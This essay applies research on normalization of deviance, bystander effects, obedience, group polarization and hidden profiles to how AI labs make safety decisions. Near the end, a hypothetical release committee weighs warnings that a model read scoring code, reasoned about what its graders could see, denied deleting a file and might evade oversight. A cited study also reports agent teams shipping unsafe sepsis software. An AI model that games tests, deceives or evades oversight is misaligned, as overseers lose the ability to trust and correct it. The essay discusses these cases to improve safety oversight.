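Workers routinely depart from written procedures, and they are often right to. *Compliance and initiative*, a study of people who make radioactive drugs for medical use, found that the written norm did not cover every possible problem, such as an equipment leak. The operators added their own steps, such as tying a "knot" and making grooves in vials, and these became part of the group's routine. An auditor could record each step as a deviation without learning why the operators needed it. In one paper that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed, firefighters claimed that wearing protective equipment correctly can get in the way of saving lives.

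Vaughan's stricter definition avoids most of these problems because it covers official decisions to accept a danger, not the many small adjustments that make a job possible. But whether a decision is deviant depends on who sets the norm. Vaughan found that flying with known flaws conformed to NASA's rules. "The Acceptable Risk Process", a NASA document written before the first shuttle flight, explained that some risks would remain after engineers had done everything they could, and that they would then have to decide whether those risks were acceptable. Outsiders called the booster decisions deviant only after seven people had died. If "deviance" means only that outsiders condemn a practice after a disaster, then any practice that came before the disaster can be called deviant.

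The best way to identify deviance is to compare an organization with its own earlier standard. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's general rules allowed staff to accept a flaw, but its specific expectation was that hot gas would never touch the booster seals. Staff followed the general rules each time they relaxed that expectation. An outsider can check both the compliance and the relaxation in documents that predate the accident.

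### Shared belief or an order from above?

Vaughan's harshest critics argue that her account excuses the people in charge. Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, argues that calling the launch a "mistake" trivializes it and hides who was accountable. Four managers had reversed their engineers' advice. Vaughan herself reports that senior NASA officials deliberately weakened the agency's internal safety system, and Allinson rejects the idea that this was an ordinary part of office life. He also points out that nobody told the astronauts about the seals. A sincere belief that the risk was acceptable would not explain why NASA never asked the astronauts whether they accepted it.

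In *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, Dekker and Nyce (2013) make the related complaint that the whole field has paid too little attention to power. They quote Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which argues that official inquiries so often settle on operator error because blaming the design would mean expensive repairs and blaming management would threaten those in charge. They also quote the sociologist Susan Silbey, who warns that talk of culture obscures conflicts of interest and often makes low-level workers responsible for what the organization did. "Culture" is also a vague diagnosis. According to NASA (2013), it was not clear what the Columbia investigators meant when they named it as a primary cause.

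Vaughan has a good answer to part of this. She spreads the blame upward by tracing the pressure on the boosters back to the White House and Congress, which cut the shuttle's budget, and to NASA leaders, who sped up the launch schedule to keep their funding. Silbey (2009) lists Vaughan, along with Perrow, among the sociologists who are more skeptical about "safety culture". Explaining why managers sincerely believed something also leaves open whether they were negligent in coming to believe it.

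Vaughan's argument is weaker where she makes the launch sound inevitable. Allinson quotes her as writing that "it is unlikely that the decision they reached could have been otherwise". But earlier that evening, before asking for a break from the conference call, Thiokol's managers had supported their engineers' recommendation against launching. The same people, working in the same culture, reached opposite decisions within a few hours.

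Those who opposed the launch did not describe a shared belief either. Thiokol's Allan McDonald told Retro Report that he was "really worried" about the seals as soon as he heard the forecast. Boisjoly argued against the launch until his managers stopped listening. Vaughan replies that the engineers who objected that night had produced the charts that justified the earlier flights, but they could have signed those charts without believing them. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, accepts most of Vaughan's case but notes that she had fairly limited access to events inside Thiokol, where people may have been more worried than the record suggests. Recommending against a launch was extremely unusual, and he thinks it telling that the engineers were willing to do so without firm data.

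Some of Vaughan's evidence is ambiguous on this point. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but "really I'm not of that grade structure". Vaughan cites this as an example of engineers conforming to hierarchy. But the engineer could equally have had doubts and felt that acting on them was a job for somebody more senior, which is closer to diffusion of responsibility. Feynman found that managers thought a disaster about a thousand times less likely than working engineers did. This is also hard to reconcile with the two groups sharing a view of the risk, although Feynman was asking after the accident and about the whole shuttle.

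Normalization of deviance explains the flights up to 1985 better than the teleconference before Challenger's launch. By then, people were openly arguing about the danger, and those with authority made the decision. Earlier decisions to accept the risk still mattered because they gave managers tests and precedents to cite, while the engineers had to argue for a limit that no review had set.

### Five conditions

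These objections suggest a stricter way to use the idea. To say that an organization has normalized deviance, an investigator should be able to show all of the following:

1. The organization had a standard before the trouble began, preferably in a dated document.
2. Someone observed a signal that breached the standard, and a record from the time confirms that they noticed it.
3. A person or body with the authority to stop the work officially accepted the signal.
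4. The standard became looser as a result, so that later reviewers judged new signals against the new version.
5. The cycle repeated.

Challenger's seals meet all five conditions, and Columbia's foam appears to. The other two cases that Barkett and colleagues use fit less well. By their account, operators at Three Mile Island handled minor anomalies through informal workarounds and did not report them systematically, so it is hard to find a point at which the anomalies were officially accepted. The 737 MAX crashed twice because software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. Boeing had expanded the software's authority during development and let it depend on a single sensor, and an assessment found each change acceptable. But these were design choices, and it is hard to identify an observation before the first crash that breached a standard and that Boeing then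 accepted. Both cases may still share much with Challenger, including production pressure at Boeing and poor flow of information at Three Mile Island.

None of the five conditions requires a disaster to have occurred, so a researcher could apply them to organizations that have never had one and count how many meet them. This would begin to supply the comparison that the literature lacks.

Several findings would count against the diagnosis. If the organization stopped work or tightened its rules after the signal, it did the opposite of normalizing. If nobody noticed the signal before the accident, an epistemic accident is more likely. A shortcut that workers hid from their managers is ordinary rule-breaking, and a single waiver that no later review relied on is only an exception. The test also misses organizations that never wrote down a standard, because they cannot meet the first condition,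 though they may be in more danger than those that did.

Telling normalization apart from amoral calculation requires evidence about what people believed. Vaughan gave up her hypothesis of misconduct after finding that the three most controversial decisions had all followed NASA procedure. For example, the commission had thought that "waiving" a launch constraint meant ignoring it, but a waiver was a signed record of an extra review. Meiksins objects that this reasoning "tends to assume what needs to be proven", since people can follow the rules while knowing that the result is dangerous.

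Better evidence of calculation would be a private risk estimate much worse than the official one, a memo weighing likely deaths against the cost of delay, or a deliberate effort to keep information from someone who could have stopped the work. If people were normalizing, their private and official views should roughly match. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the seals, because boosters with failed parachutes sank and were expensive to lose, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings". He said this six years after the accident, but if his account is honest, his behavior is hard to call calculation, because someone who expected the O-rings to destroy a shuttle would not have spent more time on the parachutes.

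Learning is harder to rule out, because an organization that learns will also relax some of its standards. Barkett and colleagues expect learning to qualify or strengthen safety thresholds, and normalization to make the rules more permissive. That criterion would wrongly count dropping a useless precaution as normalization. A more useful criterion is whether staff ran a test that could have proved them wrong, set a new limit in advance, and stopped when a later result exceeded it. Thiokol did the first two in 1984, when it set its limit on O-ring erosion. The next year a nozzle O-ring eroded by nearly twice that limit, and NASA kept flying the shuttle.

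## Do people act less when responsibility is shared or ordered from above?

The engineer who felt too junior to stop Challenger's launch was one of many people who could have objected, and his superiors were willing to launch. Psychologists have mostly studied the effects of shared responsibility and of authority separately. Research on shared responsibility began after Kitty Genovese was murdered in 1964. The New York Times reported that 38 people had watched a man attack her for more than half an hour without calling the police. Later researchers have questioned that story, but commentators at the time took it as a sign of moral decay. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané suspected instead that the witnesses had held back because of one another.

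### The seizure and the smoke

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to discuss their personal problems over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter claimed not to be listening. The other voices each student heard were recordings. In one recording, a man mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer, begged for help, said he was going to die and choked. Each student believed that zero, one or four other people could also hear him.

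| People who could supposedly hear | Reported the seizure before the recording cut off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one would report by the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where N is the first column and p is the second. By the cutoff, the victim would have been about equally likely to get help from a group of any of these sizes, but he would have waited longer with five listeners. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the fit, a lone listener would have helped about half the time and a group of five not at all. The samples were small, with 13 students each in the first and last rows and 26 in the middle one.

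The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right when the experimenter came in. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help and had never decided against it. More time would probably not have led them to act, because nobody who had waited three minutes went for help in the remaining three.

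Students also said that the other listeners had not affected what they did, although the results show otherwise. This makes it harder to detect diffusion of responsibility by asking staff about it, since people may be able to say that they were worried without knowing why they did nothing.

In another 1968 experiment, Latané and Darley had male students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 reported it within six minutes. When the room also contained two accomplices who ignored the smoke, only one student in ten did. The researchers then ran eight groups of three real participants. If each participant had been as likely to act as a student on his own, 98% of groups would have included someone who reported the smoke. Only three of the eight groups did, so a group was less likely to report the smoke than a student alone.

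*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) lists three explanations that psychologists usually give for results like these. The first is diffusion of responsibility. The second is pluralistic ignorance, in which people who are unsure whether anything is wrong see that everyone else looks calm and conclude that nothing is wrong. The third is evaluation apprehension, the fear of looking foolish after raising a false alarm.

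The intercom experiment is better evidence for diffusion of responsibility because the students could not see how anyone else was reacting, although some may have assumed that another listener had already gone for help. The smoke experiment is easier to explain by pluralistic ignorance. Students who didn't report the smoke often explained it as steam or vapor from the air conditioning. Making one person responsible for reporting smoke would not help much if that person thought it was steam.

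### When the danger is obvious

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, so a typical person with others present was less helpful than about 64% of people who were alone. The difference is real but much smaller than in the original experiments.

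The bystander effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders knew each other. It was also weaker when the other bystanders were real participants than when they were passive accomplices or voices from another room. The original experiments relied heavily on accomplices and recorded voices, so they probably exaggerate the effect among real people who are free to act.

In an experiment reported by The Psychologist, the presence of another person reduced helping far less when the situation was more dangerous. Participants saw a man become violent toward a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those with someone beside them. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognize a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which leaves less doubt about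 whether to act.

Street fights are also usually obvious emergencies. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I Be Helped?*, studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of intervention by about 10%.

That finding is compatible with the bystander effect. The average conflict had about 16 bystanders and fewer than four intervened, so most people did nothing even though the victim usually got help. Philpot and colleagues did not test whether the same people would have been more likely to step in if they had been alone. They counted a calming gesture as intervention, but they could not detect bystanders who only spoke, because the footage was silent. The study is good evidence that crowds usually respond to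 open violence, but weaker evidence of how they respond to a danger that people have to interpret.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Economists have another explanation, in which people care just as much in a group but hope that someone else will act. In the volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, each of N people gains a benefit b if at least one of them acts. Anyone who acts loses a smaller amount, c. A person alone will always act, but in a group each person would prefer that someone else did.

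Suppose the players cannot communicate and all follow the same strategy. In equilibrium, each does nothing with some probability q, and q must make acting and waiting equally attractive. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Acting is worth b − c, because it guarantees the benefit at a cost.
2. Waiting is worth b(1 − qᴺ⁻¹), because it pays off only if at least one of the other N − 1 people acts.
3. Setting these equal gives qᴺ⁻¹ = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).
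4. The chance that nobody acts is qᴺ, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If the burden of acting is a tenth of the benefit, each of two people acts 90% of the time, and neither acts 1% of the time. In a group of ten, each person acts only about 23% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to about 7.7%. That chance approaches 10% as the group grows. If the burden fell to a hundredth of the benefit, the chance that nobody in a group of ten acts would be only 0.6%.

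The game also has equilibria in which one person always acts and the others never do. These don't require anyone to feel differently about responsibility, but the group needs some way to determine who acts, such as a job description.

Experiments support the model's prediction about individuals better than its prediction about groups. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer, which contradicts the model.

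Campos-Mercade found the same pattern when participants watched another person lose money until somebody paid to stop the loss. They could see exactly how much help was needed, so pluralistic ignorance was not a factor. Most participants who were alone helped at once. Those in groups of two waited several seconds, and those in groups of four waited longer, probably hoping that someone else would pay. Yet victims got help sooner and more often in larger groups.

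The reason seems to be that people differ. About 30% of the participants never helped, so a victim with a single bystander had about a 30% chance of facing someone who would never help. With four bystanders drawn at random, the chance that all of them were like that was less than 1%. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), a related paper, concludes that one person is more likely than a group to produce the moral outcome if most people would act morally, and less likely if most would not. If that rule holds at an AI lab, giving one person sole responsibility for a danger is a good idea when most of the staff are conscientious, but risky when most aren't.

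Real workers may not behave strategically at all. *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 2,000 people were hired online to check forum comments for hate speech. The workers could then volunteer for a second batch, and everyone on a team would get a bonus if at least one member did. Between 51% and 55% volunteered whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members, so roughly 150 people volunteered in each of the largest teams, although one was enough to earn the bonus.

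Workers who expected a teammate to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of free riding. Team size did matter in a follow-up experiment, where the researchers made clear that volunteering served no purpose beyond the money. People who believe in their work may therefore be less likely to leave it to others. But volunteering to read 30 more comments is much easier than telling colleagues that their product is unsafe.

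### Following orders

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, studied whether people would keep hurting someone when an authority told them to. An experimenter instructed participants to give another man an electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test, and to increase the voltage each time. The man was an accomplice and received no shocks. In the first version that Milgram published, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

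In a later variation, participants did only a supporting task while an accomplice gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. This is the variation most like work in a large organization, where the person who writes a report rarely makes the final decision. Milgram thought people in this role could see themselves as instruments carrying out someone else's wishes. They might also have thought refusing was useless, since the other man could carry on without them. The result doesn't show whether participants felt less responsible or realistically judged that they had little power.

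Other people's example also mattered. When two accomplices posing as fellow participants refused to go on, only 4 of 40 real participants continued to 450 volts.

Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's experiment in 2009. For ethical reasons, he stopped everyone just after 150 volts, when the victim first demanded to be let out. Most of Milgram's participants who passed that point had gone on to the maximum of 450 volts. In Burger's study, 28 of 40 participants were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 33 of 40 in the matching version of Milgram's. Seeing one other person refuse made little difference this time, as 19 of 30 participants still continued. Burger's results suggest that people had not become much more defiant in 45 years, though nobody knows how many of his participants would have gone to 450 volts.

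The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher dispute that participants were simply obeying. In their "engaged followership" account, people continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed the research was worthwhile. Participants who hesitated heard a fixed series of prompts. The last prompt told them they had no choice, and it worked badly. In Burger's study, nobody who heard it continued. This evidence is limited because only people who had already resisted several times heard the last prompt. Haslam, Reicher and a colleague later tested the prompts separately in a milder task, and appeals to the needs of the experiment still worked better than direct orders.

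There is also some doubt about whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalyzed his records in 2020 and found that those who were convinced were more likely to refuse. So his finding that 26 of 40 participants obeyed to the end probably overstates how many people would knowingly give a stranger severe shocks.

Telling employees they are personally responsible might help if they follow orders because they feel like instruments. But if they obey because they believe in the mission, they may accept full responsibility and carry on, thinking the harm is worth it. An AI lab whose staff believe their work will benefit humanity might be more exposed to this problem.

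### From strangers to professionals

Two studies tested obedience among nurses at work. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 hospital nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one of them set out to give it before an observer stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with an excessive dose of Valium, which the nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give it. The samples are small and the studies differed in several ways, but the second suggests that professionals can resist an authority when they understand the danger and have someone to consult.

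An evaluator whose job is to test a model for one particular risk has a clear duty, which makes them less like a bystander and more like the student who thought nobody else could hear the seizure. Colleagues also know one another, can talk, and have months to act, so the percentages from experiments on strangers should not transfer directly. Other differences make people less likely to act. An odd test result is ambiguous, more like smoke from a vent than a street fight, and raising a false alarm could lose someone a promotion as well as embarrass them.

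The experiments are probably most useful for thinking about dangers that no one's job covers. A team can do every assigned task properly while nobody checks whether the finished system is safe.

There is some evidence of this from teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They told the models that the software must catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but meeting both targets was impossible. Each model worked either alone or as a team of nine agents, with a manager dividing the work among eight programmers.

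With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught sepsis 59 percentage points less often than the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap across the models.

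Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, and most reliably when the manager also wrote a safety specification. This closely resembles the volunteer's dilemma, where a group does best if everyone knows whose job it is to act. But Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may simply have been following instructions to work on one part of the program. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were 3 to 17 points. Testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

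## Do committees accept more risk than their members would alone?

In a master's thesis at MIT, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, Stoner (1961) tested the common expectation that a committee will be more careful than its members would be alone. The participants, graduate students of management, answered choice dilemmas, in which a character chooses between a safe option and a risky one with a better outcome if it succeeds, such as keeping a secure job or joining a new company that might fail. Working alone, each participant first marked the lowest chance of success, from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10, at which they would advise taking the risk. They then discussed the dilemma in a small group and agreed on one answer.

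*Deliberative Trouble?* (Sunstein, 2000) reports that 12 of 13 groups moved toward risk. If groups were equally likely to move either way, at least 12 of 13 would move toward risk only about once in 600 tries. *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (Wallach, Kogan and Bem, 1962) found the same "risky shift" using 12 dilemmas. Members' private answers moved as far as the group's did, and were still riskier two to six weeks later. People who had no discussion did not shift. The shift was usually small, but researchers kept finding it.

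The same researchers then ran a version in which male students could win or lose real money. In *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups*, they attributed the shift to diffusion of responsibility, the idea that people gamble more in a group because each person bears less of the blame if the gamble fails.

Diffusion of responsibility can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts more risk on every question. Groups reliably become more cautious when they discuss whether someone should marry, or should board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Diffusion also has trouble explaining why people kept their riskier views weeks later, when they answered alone and no longer shared responsibility.

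### Why discussion pushes groups further

Psychologists came to treat risky and cautious shifts as examples of group polarization, in which discussion moves a group further in the direction it already leaned. In Stoner's data, groups shifted most on questions where members had started out well toward the risky end. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* describes American groups shifting toward risk and Taiwanese groups shifting toward caution. The Americans had started out more willing to take risks, and the median view before discussion predicted the direction of each group's shift.

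One cause is that members hear new arguments from each other. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example in which three people choose between options A and B. There are seven arguments for A and four for B, all equally convincing. Everyone knows all four arguments for B and the same four for A, and each person also knows one argument for A that the others don't. Each person therefore slightly prefers A at first, by five arguments to four. If they share everything they know, each ends up with seven arguments to four. The group's preference for A has become more extreme, but justifiably, because each member has learned two more good arguments for it.

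People also compare themselves with one another. Someone who likes to think of themselves as daring may favor more risk after learning that others are just as daring. Sunstein reports that seeing other people's answers, without any discussion, produces about half the usual risky shift.

*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments, with 455 students, for which these explanations predict opposite results. The researchers formed groups made up of opposing camps of similar size. The camps moved much closer together, as they should have if arguments were the main cause, since each camp would hear points it hadn't considered. If comparison were the main cause, they should have moved apart.

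A committee may accept more or less risk than its members would alone, depending on which way they lean before the discussion. A release committee that meets after months of launch preparations may well favor release at the start, and discussion would then make it more confident. A committee of worried safety researchers would probably become more worried. Including people from both sides should limit this effect, provided neither side is a token minority.

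These results come mostly from people giving advice about imaginary situations, and people can behave differently in real ones. Sunstein cites a study in which burglars became more cautious when they discussed a burglary together but took more risks when they committed burglaries together.

### Was Challenger a case of groupthink?

In the 1970s the Yale psychologist Irving Janis proposed a different reason for bad group decisions, which he called groupthink. Members of a cohesive group care so much about agreement that they stop examining their choices properly. He thought this was most likely when the group was under stress, was cut off from outside advice and had a leader who had already made a preference clear. Janis listed eight symptoms, including overconfidence, self-censorship, pressure on dissenters, stereotyping of outsiders and a shared habit of explaining warnings away.

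According to Astronomy magazine, social scientists at first used groupthink to explain the Challenger launch, and found many symptoms of it. NASA had never lost anyone in flight, which could have made its staff overconfident. The engineers who objected worked for a contractor, so NASA's managers could dismiss them as outsiders. It also seems to fit that nobody spoke when a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and that two managers didn't mention the seals when they telephoned their superior that night.

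But the call was an unusual setting for groupthink. People from two organizations, in three places, argued for much of the evening, and Boisjoly and McDonald did not censor themselves. Thiokol's managers initially opposed the launch, so they were not protecting an existing consensus when they changed their minds. Pressure from an important customer explains the reversal at least as well as groupthink does.

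Vaughan rejected groupthink as the explanation and instead proposed normalization of deviance, a process across the whole organization that had begun years before the call. She told Astronomy that NASA's managers "were surprised as everyone else", which suggests they hadn't been suppressing doubts to keep the peace. This is a good objection to groupthink as an explanation of the earlier flights, but it is less decisive about the half hour that Thiokol's managers spent off the line, when a few colleagues did have to agree quickly.

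Experimental support for Janis is mixed. Groups tend to consider fewer options when a leader announces a preference early, but researchers have not consistently found that close-knit groups decide worse. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which groups with a norm of critical thinking outperformed groups with a norm of consensus. That fits the idea that wanting to agree is harmful, though a group can want to agree without being close-knit. Groups of strangers can also overlook decisive evidence, for a reason largely unrelated to loyalty.

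### Facts that only one person knows

Stasser and Titus also consider a harder version of their example. The members still all know the four arguments for B, but they all know only one of the seven arguments for A. The other six are divided among them, two each. Each member now knows three arguments for A and four for B, and so prefers B, although the group together knows seven for A and four for B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the group can identify the best option only by pooling what its members know.

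To test whether groups would pool their members' information, Stasser and Titus had students meet in groups of four to choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good points and four bad ones. When every student had read all the points, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In 38 other groups, each student saw only two of A's good points but all four bad ones. The four students together still had every fact, and the researchers had warned them that their information might differ, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

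In one version, every student received information that favored B. Private support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterward, although a proper exchange of facts should have reduced it. Students also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion, most of which they had all read beforehand. Each of the seven groups that chose A included at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

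Groups are more likely to discuss facts that every member knows than facts only one member knows, partly because of simple probability. Suppose each of five people has a 0.3 probability of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all five know has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Five reviewers are more likely than one to raise an alarm for the same reason, but this assumes that all five can see the danger. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which makes the problem worse.

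Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Nicholson and colleagues report that groups made better decisions when they pooled more of their unique facts (a correlation of 0.56). The share of the discussion spent on those facts was more weakly correlated with decision quality (0.25), which suggests that mentioning each fact matters more than dwelling on it.

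These studies show how groups perform when an experimenter has arranged the facts to mislead them, but not how often real committees face that situation. If everyone's private information supports the same conclusion as the shared report, a committee that discusses only the report will still get the right answer.

Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a hidden profile to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organizations, in groups of three. Only a fifth of the groups chose the best of three job candidates, fewer than expected by chance, yet the members were satisfied with how they had decided. Some groups followed a formal procedure, either listing pros and cons or assigning each member a candidate to defend. These groups felt they had weighed the evidence better, but their decisions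 were no better. With only 47 groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also hadn't told the members that their information differed, which real board members would usually know.

In *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons let senior executives gather their own information about job candidates instead of assigning facts to each of them. The executives still mentioned facts they had in common more than facts only one of them knew. AI agents may have similar trouble. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports failures by groups of agents on tasks a single agent could solve with all the facts.

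In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups found the best option when they exchanged facts before preferences, against 7% when they gave their preferences first. Telling members who knew what also improved decisions, but making the group accountable to an outside audience did not. One team of researchers calculated that almost half of groups would still miss the best option even if members shared every fact, because people discount facts that count against their first choice.

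### Five weak warnings

Consider an invented committee of five deciding whether to release an AI model. All five have read a report showing that the model passed its tests, and from this they put the chance that it evades human oversight at 2%. They agree that they would delay the release if that chance reached 10%. Each also knows something that the others don't:

- An evaluator saw the model open a file of scoring code during one test.
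- A security engineer found a gap in the sandbox's network log.
- A researcher noticed a passage in the model's written reasoning about what its graders could see.
- A product manager heard from a trial customer that the model had denied deleting a file.
- A monitoring engineer saw fewer alerts than the previous model had produced, although this one made more mistakes.

Each observation could easily have an innocent explanation. Suppose the odds that the model evades oversight start at 1 to 49. Suppose also that the observations are independent, and that each is only twice as likely if the model evades oversight as if it doesn't. Each observation then doubles the odds.

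| Warnings a member knows about | Chance that the model evades oversight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 40% |

Using only their own information, all five members would put the danger at 4% and vote for release. Their combined evidence puts it at 40%, four times the level at which they had agreed to delay. Each member has correctly judged that one weak warning is too little to stop a release, and nobody has hidden anything or left the judgment to someone else.

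The outcome then depends on how readily members speak. A member needs to know about three warnings to favor delay. If two people mention theirs, the other three each know about three, and a majority votes to delay. If fewer than two speak, the committee releases the model. When each member mentions their warning with probability 0.3, the chance of release is 53%. If the chair asks everyone for their smallest worry and that probability rises to 0.6, the chance of release falls to 9%.

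The 40% figure holds only if the warnings are independent. If a single faulty logging tool caused three of them, those three should count as roughly one, and the danger would be about 14%. The committee would also have to discuss the warnings to discover that they shared a cause.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles this example in some ways. Its members review the same Capabilities Report but work in different parts of the company, so each may know things the report leaves out. The rule that staff must put odd findings in the report should turn some private warnings into shared ones, if the person who noticed them thought they were worth writing down.

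OpenAI has mostly described the documents the group reads and the recommendations it can make, so outsiders can't tell whether members state their preferences before discussing the evidence, or how often a member raises something that wasn't in the report. The experiments on students and Dutch board members are only indirect evidence about such a group. Better evidence would come from having each member write down a risk estimate and any private worries before the meeting, then comparing those notes with the group's recommendation.

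## When many people build an AI model, who is responsible for its risks?

The committee with five unspoken warnings could release a dangerous model even though every member had judged their own evidence correctly. If the model then hurt people, an investigator would find it hard to say who was to blame. This is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that the decisions of a modern state have this problem because so many officials contribute to them. He preferred to ask what each person had caused and chosen, because he thought the usual answers, blaming whoever was in charge or blaming the whole group, distorted the idea of responsibility.

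The problem of many hands can occur without diffusion of responsibility. Diffusion concerns how much duty people feel before something happens, while the problem of many hands concerns who can fairly be held responsible afterward. Even if ten engineers all felt a strong duty to act, an investigator might still be unable to say whose mistake mattered.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her argument and updates it for machine learning. Nobody at a software company makes every decision, and separate teams write separate parts of a program. The program also depends on other companies' software and on hardware that can fail. Nissenbaum identified three more barriers to accountability: developers excuse errors as inevitable "bugs", people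 blame the computer, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. Machine learning makes the "bugs" excuse more plausible, because even a good model will sometimes be wrong.

A standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), the causes included software errors, inadequate testing and poor investigation of earlier accidents. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them, and she did not notice that the machine was set to overdose a patient. The researchers who analyzed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person, because each failure might have been harmless without the others.

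### Four meanings of "responsible"

The question is hard partly because people use "responsible" in several senses. Someone is causally responsible for a harm if their act or omission contributed to it, and legally responsible if a court could punish them or make them pay. They have role responsibility if preventing the harm was part of their job. They are morally responsible if it would be fair to blame them. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers think a person is morally responsible only if they helped cause the outcome, could have known what might follow and were free to act differently.

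Any one of these can be missing while the others are present, as in these invented cases:

- An evaluator signs off on a test that they never ran, but the test would not have detected the danger anyway. The evaluator neglected their job, deserves blame and may have committed fraud, but did not cause the harm. Strictly, the blame is for the false signature.
- A contractor who maintains a lab's safety filter installs an update with a flaw that nobody could have found. The contractor caused the harm while doing their job, and could be liable under a law that doesn't require fault, but blaming them would be unfair.
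- A salesperson illegally destroys a customer's report of dangerous behavior to protect a deal. The salesperson helped cause the harm and deserves blame, but had no safety role.
- A release manager knowingly ignores a failed test for a danger that no law covers. The manager caused the harm, neglected their job and deserves blame, but has no legal liability.

A lab can therefore have someone who is responsible for a risk in one sense but no one who is responsible for it in another. An organization chart shows only role responsibility, and it may not show even that for a danger that falls between two teams' duties.

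### A release that most reviewers oppose

Voting can also produce a group decision that differs from what the members want. Suppose three reviewers may release a model only if its capability is below a threshold and its safeguards hold. They vote on each condition separately.

| | Is capability below the threshold? | Do the safeguards hold? | Would this reviewer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
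| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the two conditions wins a majority vote, so the rules permit release, but two of the three reviewers would withhold the model. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit on why neither option is attractive. The committee can follow its votes on the conditions and do something most members reject, or follow its members' views on release and contradict its own findings.

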